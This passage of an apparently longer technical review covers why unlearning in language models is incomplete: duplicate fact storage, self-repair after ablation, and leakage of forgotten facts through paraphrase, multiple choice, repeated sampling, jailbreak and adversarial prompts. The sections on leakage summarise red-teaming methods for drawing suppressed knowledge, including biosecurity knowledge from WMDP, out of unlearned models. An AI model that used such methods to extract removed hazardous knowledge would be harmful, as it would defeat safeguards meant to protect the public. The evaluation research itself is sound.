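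A second test supports the duplication. The researchers trained the models on every fact as a plain question but left some facts out of the two-hop questions. For example, a model might learn from "Who is Ann's boss?" that the answer is Mary, but never see a two-hop question that depended on Ann's boss. Without written reasoning, no model could use such a fact as the second hop. The models could answer new combinations only if each fact had already appeared in the same position in another two-hop question. Separate stores for the two positions would produce this result.

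Johnston and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity more directly, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a model's activations. The probes did no better on models that could handle new two-hop questions than on models that had memorised every answer separately. The models may represent the bridge entity in a form that linear probes cannot read, but the evidence for two stores comes only from capacity and from which questions the models could answer.

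### A deeper copy does not appear by itself

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain why plain questions fail to create the deeper copy. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions built from 95 percent of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from that 95 percent. Accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact came from the other 5 percent, although the model could recall that fact perfectly well when asked for it alone.

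On a single-fact question, the lower layers retrieve the answer by about layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn it into output, and the researchers could reproduce this step almost exactly with one linear transformation. On a two-hop question, layer 5 holds the bridge entity, and the upper layers have to look up another fact about it. Training on single facts never trains the upper layers to do this second lookup.

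Two repairs support the explanation. The researchers trained the upper layers directly on the missing facts, presented as internal activations, and accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. They also built a looped model, in which the upper four layers reuse the weights of the lower four, so one copy of a fact could serve for both hops. This model correctly answered 97 percent of questions in which only the second fact came from the missing 5 percent, and 84 percent of those in which both facts did.

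The success of looped models seems to depend on which tokens they are trained to predict. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models to predict every token, as real language models do, whereas controlled studies usually train them only on the answer. Under this training, standard and looped models answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop example. A new looped design, which passes the bridge entity to the second loop as if it were an input word, answered them almost perfectly in two of its three variants when trained only on answers. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined. The model failed at the second hop, even though it could still recall both facts.

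Large pretrained models have related difficulties. *Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Biran and colleagues, found that they often identify the bridge entity correctly but fail to use it in later layers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The known fact may have appeared in enough settings during the original training to be available at the necessary depth, unlike a newly taught fact.

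Models may not always answer two-hop questions one hop at a time. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in Llama 3 the final answer is often readable from the activations at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, and that this happens more often in longer chains. A model that works in this order may have memorised the combination or found a shortcut, so correct two-hop answers from a large model don't prove that it stores a second copy of the fact.

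### Facts learned in one direction

A model may also have to store a fact separately for each direction in which someone can ask about it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when prompted with a description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when prompted with a name. When the training statements put the name first instead, the correct name was no more probable than a random one when the model was prompted with the description. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order, did not help.

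The models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference. Training on the statement had changed the weights in a way that let the models recall the fact in only one direction.

Berglund and colleagues saw a weaker version of this with real people. When asked to name a celebrity's parent, GPT-4 answered correctly 79 percent of the time. When given the parents from those correct answers and asked to name their child, it succeeded 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each direction appeared in GPT-4's training text.

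*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models given standard training still scored near zero on reversed questions across several benchmarks, including in tests of Gemma-3 4B. But changing the fine-tuning data can reduce this problem. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to raise a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50 percent.

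Coda-Forno and colleagues got similar improvements by hiding words and training models to restore them. On invented celebrities, accuracy reached 86.4 percent for BERT, which can read the words on both sides of a gap, and 45 percent for a Gemma model trained with a related method. When the researchers never trained the models to restore the first entity in a statement, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. Training had to cover the reverse prediction, just as it had to cover the second position in Johnston and colleagues' two-hop questions.

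They also looked for a representation shared by the two directions of a fact. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. They take this as a sign that the model stores the two directions separately. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they compared activations just before the model answers. The model is about to produce "Uriah Hawthorne" in one direction and "Abyssal Melodies" in the other, so the activations would differ even if both directions drew on one store.

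An editing experiment gives firmer support. Niu and colleagues used ROME, which rewrites feed-forward weights, to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". GPT-2 XL had learned the fact in both directions during its original training, and editing one direction did not change the other.

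The reversal curse matters for unlearning when a model can answer in both directions. If the two directions needed separate training, a forget set containing only questions about who Reid Perry's father is may leave the link from Richard Perry to his children intact. The reversal curse alone is weak evidence about leakage, since a model that never learned the reverse direction can't leak the fact that way.

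### From small models to large ones

The clearest measurements of duplicate storage come from the least realistic models. The largest model Johnston and colleagues trained had 15 million parameters, about one five-hundredth the size of Llama-3-8B. They presented facts in a single question template, with relations drawn at random, so no general pattern could help predict them. They also trained the models close to their storage limit, where a capacity test can reveal duplicates, and they leave open whether large models come near such limits.

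A near-zero score in an eight-layer network is also no guide to what a leading model can do with well-known facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested models on questions that combine real facts, with no written reasoning allowed. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 percent of two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions. Both models have since been superseded.

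The dependence on training seems to carry over better to large models. In small models, a fact becomes usable in a new position or direction when training uses it that way. GPT-4o's failure to combine two newly taught facts suggests that this still holds in a large model for facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Facts from the original training are different, because the training data may have included them in many wordings, in both directions and as steps in longer arguments.

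Success on unlearning benchmarks such as TOFU may overstate how well the same kind of forget set would work on knowledge from the original training. The model learns the benchmark's invented facts through fine-tuning, usually in one format, so they may be stored in fewer places than facts about real people.

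## Self-repair: what happens when part of a model is switched off

Much of the evidence for duplicate storage comes from switching off part of a model and checking whether it still gives the right answer. Switching off the part often harms the answer less than expected, because later parts of the model behave differently once the earlier part is gone, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair has several causes, some of which involve no spare copy of the knowledge, but it could also mean that a model holds spare copies and that idle ones escape unlearning.

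### Ablation and direct effect

Each attention block and feed-forward block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales this total and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component adds to the right answer's logit. This is the component's direct effect, which excludes any effect it has by changing what later components do.

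Ablation captures both kinds of influence. Researchers replace a component's output, let the rest of the model run and measure how much the logit changes. The replacement may be zeros, the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation).

If nothing later in the model reacts, the logit falls by exactly the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the departure from this:

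self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct answer's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. Suppose an attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention block, directly adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating the head reduces that contribution to about 0, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60 percent of the loss.

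### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average gap of 3.56.

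They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer the final stage away from "John". That stage consists mainly of three "name movers", which copy the remaining name to the output.

The researchers then ablated all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about who should receive the drink. The gap between the two names shrank by only 5 percent. Other heads now had large direct effects, and Wang and colleagues labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers".

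These backups were already active in the intact model, where four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally and two favoured "John". Rushing and Nanda found that the backups also copy names in ordinary text. They suggest that an earlier component signals that a name needs copying, and that the first head able to copy it does so and cancels the signal. Without that head, the signal would persist and a later head would copy the name instead. In support of this, the backups started copying names when they gave them the activations that the name movers normally receive.

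The experiment is weak evidence about stored facts, because "Mary" is already in the prompt. A head can copy the name even if the model stores no facts about Mary.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for self-repair in factual recall. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention or feed-forward layer with that layer's output on other prompts.

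In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

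Late feed-forward layers also reacted. In the intact model, they often lower the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less when the attention layers gave that token less support. The reactions were strongest when middle layers were ablated, and the attention and feed-forward layers together then restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The response was most predictable for ablations at layer 23 of 32, where a simple linear relation with the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance. This measures how regular the repair was, not how complete, and on average the repair was incomplete for every layer past the 13th.

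The feed-forward reaction can produce self-repair without a second copy. Suppose one component adds 1 to the logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Under the formula, the difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the first one's role. At layer 23, almost all of the response was of this kind.

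The increased contribution from another attention layer is a better candidate for a backup, but it does not necessarily mean that the model stores the fact twice. Attention layers move information between positions, so the model may retrieve "baseball" once, while processing Wagner's name, and layers 18 and 20 may both be able to carry it to the end of the prompt. Hochman and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence about storage because it varied which layers processed the name itself.

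### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda extended this work to ordinary text and single heads, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and noisy, varying greatly from one token to the next for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

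Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream by dividing it by its overall size. A head that supports the right answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the total. Removing it makes the total smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, then with no other reaction

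Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the right answer has a logit of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5 without rescaling. With S/S′ at 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication because the individual values were so extreme that they had to cap each one between 0 and 100 percent.

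They also traced the feed-forward reaction to small groups of neurons that normally push the answer down, but do so less when part of the model is switched off. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The important neurons differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the tokens tested.

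Attention heads can produce the same kind of repair through copy suppression. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes this mechanism in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", the early layers predict "love" again. A later head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions in web text.

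In the task with Mary and John, the name movers promote "Mary", so the same head pushes "Mary" down. Ablating the name movers leaves the head with less to suppress. This head and a similar one account for 39 percent of the self-repair in that task. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers stop.

Components seem to oppose each other often, even when none has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output, and the size of this correction depends on that output. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction that follows it. GPT-2 does not show this pattern between whole layers, so the pattern cannot explain the results with names.

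Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of such opposition. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. Instead of switching off the one or two neurons that carried most of the judgement, they varied those neurons' signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at −1 it indicates the opposite answer. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

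E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so the component pushed more toward the right answer, or less against it, as the main signal weakened. Seven of the ten testable heads in the Mary-and-John circuit also had negative slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the true-or-false task, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

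A straight line is evidence against a backup that stays off until the main component fails, but it does not rule out one that responds gradually. At λ = 0, the main neurons carry no information about the answer, so a component that still supports the right answer must get its information elsewhere. The value of "own" therefore matters as much as the slope. The researchers also chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion with negative slopes may differ in the rest of the model.

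### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup does little until another component fails, ablating it in the intact model will make it look unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components. They rank candidates by how much the effect grows:

score = effect with the main components removed − effect with them present

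The test was to pick out the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small from the 141 heads that are not name movers. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup among them, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.603 and the conditional method 0.941.

When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. Holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed raised the score to 0.983, so rescaling did not explain why the backups stood out.

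The test somewhat favours the conditional method, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight heads by their influence after the name movers were switched off. Results elsewhere were weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was 0.12.

The backups were also already somewhat active in the intact model. Together they contributed 0.57 to the gap between the names before the name movers were switched off, and 1.68 afterward.

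### From dormant backups to incomplete unlearning

Forget training might weaken the main component but leave a dormant backup able to take over. This is because a weight's gradient scales with the activation coming into it, so the output weights of a silent neuron receive no update. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, even by its gradient.

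Their measurements offer modest support. A gradient-based score identified the documented backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.650 in the intact model, and a similar score reached 0.767 after the name movers were removed. Gradients could therefore partly identify the backups before the removal, and did so better afterward. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how forget training would affect the backups.

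Unlearning differs from ablation because it weakens the main component gradually, which gives the backup time to become active and receive training too. A small model illustrates this. Let u be the strength of the main component, starting at 1, and let the backup make up a fraction v of any shortfall, starting at 0.7. The answer's score is

s = u + v(1 − u)

The gradient of s is 1 − v for the main component and 1 − u for the backup. At the start these are 0.3 and 0, so the first step changes only the main component. But as u falls, the backup's gradient grows. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the strengths change as follows:

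| Answer's score s | Main component u | Backup v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

By the time the score reaches 0, training has disabled both the original component and its backup. The backup survives only if training stops early or cannot reach it. For example, RMU's forgetting objective targets the activations at an internal layer, so no gradient reaches later layers, whether or not they contain active backups. The retain set may also protect a backup that does general work, such as copying names, because the model also uses it on the retained texts.

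Using self-repair to explain leakage has a more basic problem. The experiments ablate a component and test the model on the same prompt, so they only find backups that work for that prompt. If a model no longer answers "Who is Reid Perry's father?" after unlearning, no backup is supplying the answer to that question. A backup could explain why the model still answers the Spanish question only if it stayed inactive throughout the English training, even as the main component weakened. Self-repair experiments have not shown that such components exist.

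Ordinary fine-tuning gives some reason to think that inactive parts can become involved during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered most as they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on various tasks. The set changed substantially, even for a task the model already did well. However, attention components changed much more than the feed-forward ones that researchers usually associate with facts, and the models were learning tasks rather than losing facts.

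No published study seems to have measured self-repair directly in an unlearned model. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) is among the closest. It transplanted activations and restored original weights in unlearned versions of LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to see how much knowledge returned. This tests whether an intervention can recover the knowledge, not whether another component takes over when the main one weakens.

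Unlearning may also add new suppression. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which act like copy suppression but develop during forget training. They suppress an answer that is still in the weights. These neurons could explain leakage without any backup, since the answer would return on any route that did not activate them.

A direct test would use conditional co-ablation to find a fact's backups in the original model, then track them as the model unlearns. If the inference from dormant backups is right, the backups should keep most of their strength after the main component has lost its strength, and the model should depend on them to answer questions that reach the fact by untrained routes. These measurements are feasible, at least in small models. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) recorded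 the strength of the Hydra effect at regular intervals while training toy models, and researchers could do the same during unlearning.

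## Leakage when a question is reworded, reformatted or made multiple-choice

Most evidence about untrained routes comes from questioning unlearned models rather than examining their components. Researchers make a model unlearn a fact, then change the question and check whether the answer comes back. They may reword the question, turn it into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, use another name for the person, reverse the relation or offer a list of answers. These changes affect different parts of the model's task, so a leak can mean different things.

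### What each change does

"What is the name of Reid Perry's dad?" is a paraphrase of "Who is Reid Perry's father?" that keeps the name and the answer but changes the words around them. The model should process both questions in mostly the same way, so if it still answered the paraphrase after unlearning, that would suggest that forget training had tied the suppression to the exact wording. A useful paraphrase differs enough from the original to test this but still asks the same question. *SAUL* (2026) has a language model paraphrase each TOFU question, allowing it to copy no more than three consecutive words and forbidding it to swap a concept such as genre for a related one.

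A fill-in-the-blank (cloze) or completion prompt turns the question into a statement, such as "Reid Perry's father is ___". A model trained to answer questions with "I don't know" may still fill in the blank, because the prompt isn't phrased as a question. A correct completion would suggest that the refusal depends on the format and that the model still stores the fact.

An alias changes the name in the question, so the model has to identify the same person from different tokens. Hochman and colleagues found that a model can start retrieving facts in the early layers that process the name. A leak through the alias would suggest that forget training weakened the link from the name used in training but not the link from the alias. The test is informative only if the original model could answer questions that use the alias.

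Reversing the relation changes the answer from the father's name to the child's. Since models often have to learn the two directions separately, this leak is the least surprising of the five.

In a multiple-choice question, the correct name appears in the prompt and the model answers with a letter instead of the name. This adds several possible causes of a leak, most of them unrelated to how the model stores the fact.

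### UGBench

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built the benchmark UGBench to test whether forgetting extends beyond the exact questions in the forget set. They applied 13 unlearning methods to two models, Phi-1.3B and LLaMA2-7B, and tested them on these questions:

| Change | Source of the facts | Questions to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | TOFU | 40, 200 or 400 |
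| Rephrased by GPT-4 | Harry Potter | 50 |
| Subject replaced by an alias | ZsRE | 73 |
| Relation reversed | ZsRE | 96 |
| One further step of reasoning | ZsRE | 259 |

ZsRE is a dataset of short factual questions that researchers also use to test knowledge editing. If the forget set contains "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", the alias version replaces "Prince Charles" with "Charles Philip Arthur George", the reversed version asks who Prince William's father is, and the one-hop version asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son.

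UGBench scores TOFU's long answers by word overlap and probability, and the shorter answers by F1, which here rewards a model for giving more of the correct answer and adding less to it. Wang and colleagues conclude that all existing methods generalised poorly. The unlearned models could still produce reworded versions of the answers, and the target facts remained in their middle layers. The middle-layer finding is consistent with the facts still being stored but suppressed before they reach the output.

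These results are weaker evidence for separate routes than they appear. A high score on a reworded question shows a leak between routes only if the score on the trained wording is low. In the benchmark's comparison on TOFU, the trained wording scores higher than the rephrased one, so some of the apparent failure to generalise was a failure to forget the trained question itself.

A model can also get a higher summary score on the benchmark despite doing worse on other questions, because the score divides performance on those questions by the average score on the questions to be forgotten. A model that scores 0.6 on other questions and 0.2 on forgotten ones gets 3, while one that scores 0.3 and 0.05 gets 6.

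Wang and colleagues also propose a method, PERMU, that does not need a collection of rewordings. It adds random noise to the model's internal values for the name in each question, which makes the model predict words that fit the grammar but not the fact. It then subtracts the original predictions from the noisy ones and trains the model toward the difference. They report improvements of up to 50.13 percent in unlearning and 43.53 percent in generalisation. The method may carry over to rewordings partly because they all contain the same name. Success on paraphrases would therefore not guarantee success on questions that replace the name with an alias.

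### Earlier and later tests

UGBench followed several attempts to question unlearned models more broadly. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch et al., 2024) included tests with other languages, retraining, jailbreak prompts (written to get around a model's restrictions) and tasks that use the knowledge indirectly, but none of its eight methods was plain rewording.

*RWKU* (2024) tests unlearning on facts about famous people and varies the format of the prompts. According to *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), the benchmark covers 200 people and has 13,131 test items, including fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt. The fill-in-the-blank prompt tells the model to complete the blank in "the following question". Because this is still an explicit request, the test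 may miss knowledge that would appear if the model only had to continue a text.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods, one of them RMU, and found that simple changes to the prompt could raise accuracy on the unlearned material by as much as 1,750 percent. A rise from 2 to 37 percent would be one example. An increase of that size multiplies accuracy by 18.5, so the starting accuracy can't have been above 5.4 percent. The study also reported tenfold increases from paraphrasing. The 1,750 percent figure shows that a low score on one prompt can be misleading, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge remained.

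Forgetting is still narrow in more recent results. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models to forget scientific claims and tested them on a separate set of differently phrased questions. The models made far fewer errors on these than on the questions in the forget set, which means much of the knowledge was still accessible.

The same study found more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. Guessing would give a 50% error rate on true-or-false questions and 75% on four-option multiple choice, so the models must have kept more knowledge on multiple choice than the raw error rates suggest. Errors were also common on questions about whether a stated reason explains an assertion, but these are weaker evidence of forgetting because the models often judged both statements correctly and failed only to connect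 them.

On TOFU, *BLADE* (2026) found that adding paraphrased and altered queries to the evaluation did not change how unlearning methods ranked. This suggests that ordinary scores are still useful for comparing methods, although every method could leak more on the added queries without the ranking changing.

### Why multiple choice needs care

A multiple-choice question tests recognition, whereas a free-text question tests recall. Suppose that after unlearning, a model gives "Richard Perry" a probability of 0.02 and three wrong names 0.001 each. It will rarely produce the right name on its own. But if it chooses among the four names in proportion to those probabilities, it will be right with a probability of

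0.02 / (0.02 + 3 × 0.001) = 0.87

The same weakened association produces the correct answer 2 percent of the time in free text and 87 percent of the time on multiple choice. Results can therefore differ greatly between formats even if the model stores the fact in only one place and has only one way of retrieving it.

Multiple-choice accuracy also has to be measured relative to chance. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25 percent, so a model whose accuracy falls from 85 to 40 percent keeps (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25), or one quarter, of its above-chance accuracy. Without this correction, it would appear to keep about half of its knowledge.

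Even 25 percent can be too low a baseline, because a model can sometimes work out the answer from the options. If they are Owen Gray, Richard Perry, Xavier Ross and Martin Lee, the surname gives the answer away. If all four are Perrys, a model that knows the other three men's children may be able to rule them out. A retain-only reference model could use the same clues, so its score would show how much of the accuracy comes from them. Researchers can train such a model when the facts are invented. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) uses 2,000 new multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed.

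Models may also memorise where the right answer appears. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested this in models that answer questions about images, by rotating the answer options and comparing the original models with models retrained without the forget questions. When the options moved, the original LLaVA model's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 0.99 to 0.88, while the retrained model's stayed the same. The advantage from having trained on the questions shrank from 0.18 to 0.05 for LLaVA, but only from 0.18 to 0.15 for another model, Qwen. Much of what LLaVA had learned was evidently tied to how the answer options were arranged.

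The same experiment gives some evidence against leakage. Models got some forget questions wrong in the original order but right in every variant. For LLaVA, these made up 13 percent of questions in the unlearned models and 26 percent in the retrained one. Without the retrained model for comparison, the 13 percent would have looked like hidden knowledge. For Qwen, the shares were 4 percent in the unlearned models and zero in the retrained one.

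### Multiple choice against free text

Few benchmarks make it easy to compare question formats. Of 14 listed in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), only one has both multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared multiple-choice and free-text answers for 12 unlearning methods. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget texts about biosecurity and tested it on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons. A second model judged whether each free-text response implied the correct answer.

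NPO and RMU looked equally successful on multiple choice, with accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27, close to guessing, but they differed in free text. The original model's free-text answers implied the correct one 70 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent after NPO and 16 percent after RMU. The rate was 38 percent after ELM, which trained the model to respond like a novice.

NPO's low free-text score is partly due to damage to the model. In one example, the model repeated a meaningless string instead of answering. Fan and colleagues also found that NPO lowered the scores for all four answer letters, while RMU left them closer to their original levels but changed their order. A multiple-choice accuracy near 25 percent can therefore come from a model that has lost the fact or from one that can no longer answer properly.

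Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found a similar problem when they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP questions. A model unlearned with NPO chose that option more than 90 percent of the time. With only the original four options, the same model scored 26 percent and appeared to be guessing.

RMU's results show the opposite pattern to those of Ye and colleagues, who found that multiple choice leaked the most after models learned to refuse questions about famous people. The different forget sets may explain this. Ye and colleagues trained on question-answer pairs, so unlearning covered free-text questions but not questions answered with a letter. For NPO and RMU, the biosecurity forget set was plain text, so unlearning covered neither test format. The two formats also overlapped, at least in the example that Fan and colleagues print, where the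 free-text prompt lists the options and the original model begins its answer with "B".

Ye and colleagues' benchmark includes a test that separates the effect of answering with a letter from the effects of the rest of the multiple-choice format. Besides ordinary, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, the benchmark has questions designed to draw out the answer in tokens that forget training did not cover. If those leaked as much as the multiple-choice questions, the leakage would more likely come from the unfamiliar output than from having the correct answer in the prompt.

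### Asking the trained question again

Some leakage occurs without any change to the question. Many evaluations record only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, but deployed models often sample tokens according to their probabilities. If forget training has moved the correct answer from first to third place, these evaluations will miss it, but a user who asks the same question repeatedly may still see it.

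Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k attempts:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is the score of one answer, between 0 and 1. If every answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being correct, the probability that at least one of 128 answers is correct is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸ = 0.72. The estimate uses 200 answers and averages over all possible groups of k, which makes it steadier than drawing only k answers.

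The experiments varied temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. On TOFU, top-p mattered more, since raising the temperature had little effect as long as top-p still excluded unlikely tokens. Leakage often started with a single token. Once the model happened to produce the first part of a forgotten answer, it gave the rest with high confidence. A completion prompt that supplies the beginning of the answer might bypass the suppression in the same way.

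TOFU is the clearest control for the route-based explanation because its forget set contains the test questions and a retain-only model is available. The following results are for Llama-3.2-1B, with neither setting restricting the choice. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. Residual access is calculated with the same formula as before, using leakage scores instead of answer probabilities.

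| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Residual access, 1 attempt | Residual access, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 100% | 100% |
| Retain-only reference | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 77% | 81% |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 31% | 47% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | −50% | −27% |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.041 | −141% | −220% |

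NPO's score of 0.745 after 128 attempts overstates the leak, because a model that never saw the facts reached 0.622 by guessing. The excess over that level is still substantial for NPO and very large for gradient difference. The percentages for one attempt are rough because learning the facts had raised the score by only 0.12.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any revealing answers to the forget set. It almost eliminates correct answers, including those the reference model would have guessed. This may be desirable if any correct answer is dangerous, but the model no longer resembles one that never learned the facts.

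They also found that RMU leaked on WMDP at high randomness, both on multiple choice and in free text. The free-text result is more informative because a model that knows nothing and picks among four letters at random will still give the correct one at least once in eight tries with probability 1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90. There was also no retain-only model for WMDP, and its forget set consists of papers and passages, so unlike TOFU, it doesn't test questions the model was trained on.

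Given these results, any test of untrained routes needs a control. Researchers should put the trained question and the changed question to the same unlearned model, with the same settings and number of attempts, and compare each result with a retain-only reference. If residual access is 31 percent on the trained wording and 45 percent on a paraphrase, the change of wording accounts for at most 14 percentage points, because the other 31 points leak even with the trained wording.

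### Plain questions and adversarial prompts

A result from August 2026 shows how much this control matters. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used four methods to remove two of TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama-3.2-3B. The unlearned models apparently leaked in only 2.95 percent of answers to plain questions translated into other languages, but in an average of 73 to 84 percent of answers to adversarial prompts in English, depending on the method.

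The two figures are not comparable, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The first counts answers that share enough words with the correct one, so a correct reply in Arabic could score zero if the reference answer was in English. The second relies on a judge model that agreed with a human reviewer in seven of ten cases. In one of the other three, it counted invented occupations for an author's parents as a leak. The original model scored 87.5 percent on the adversarial prompts, but there is no such figure for a model that had never learned about the authors.

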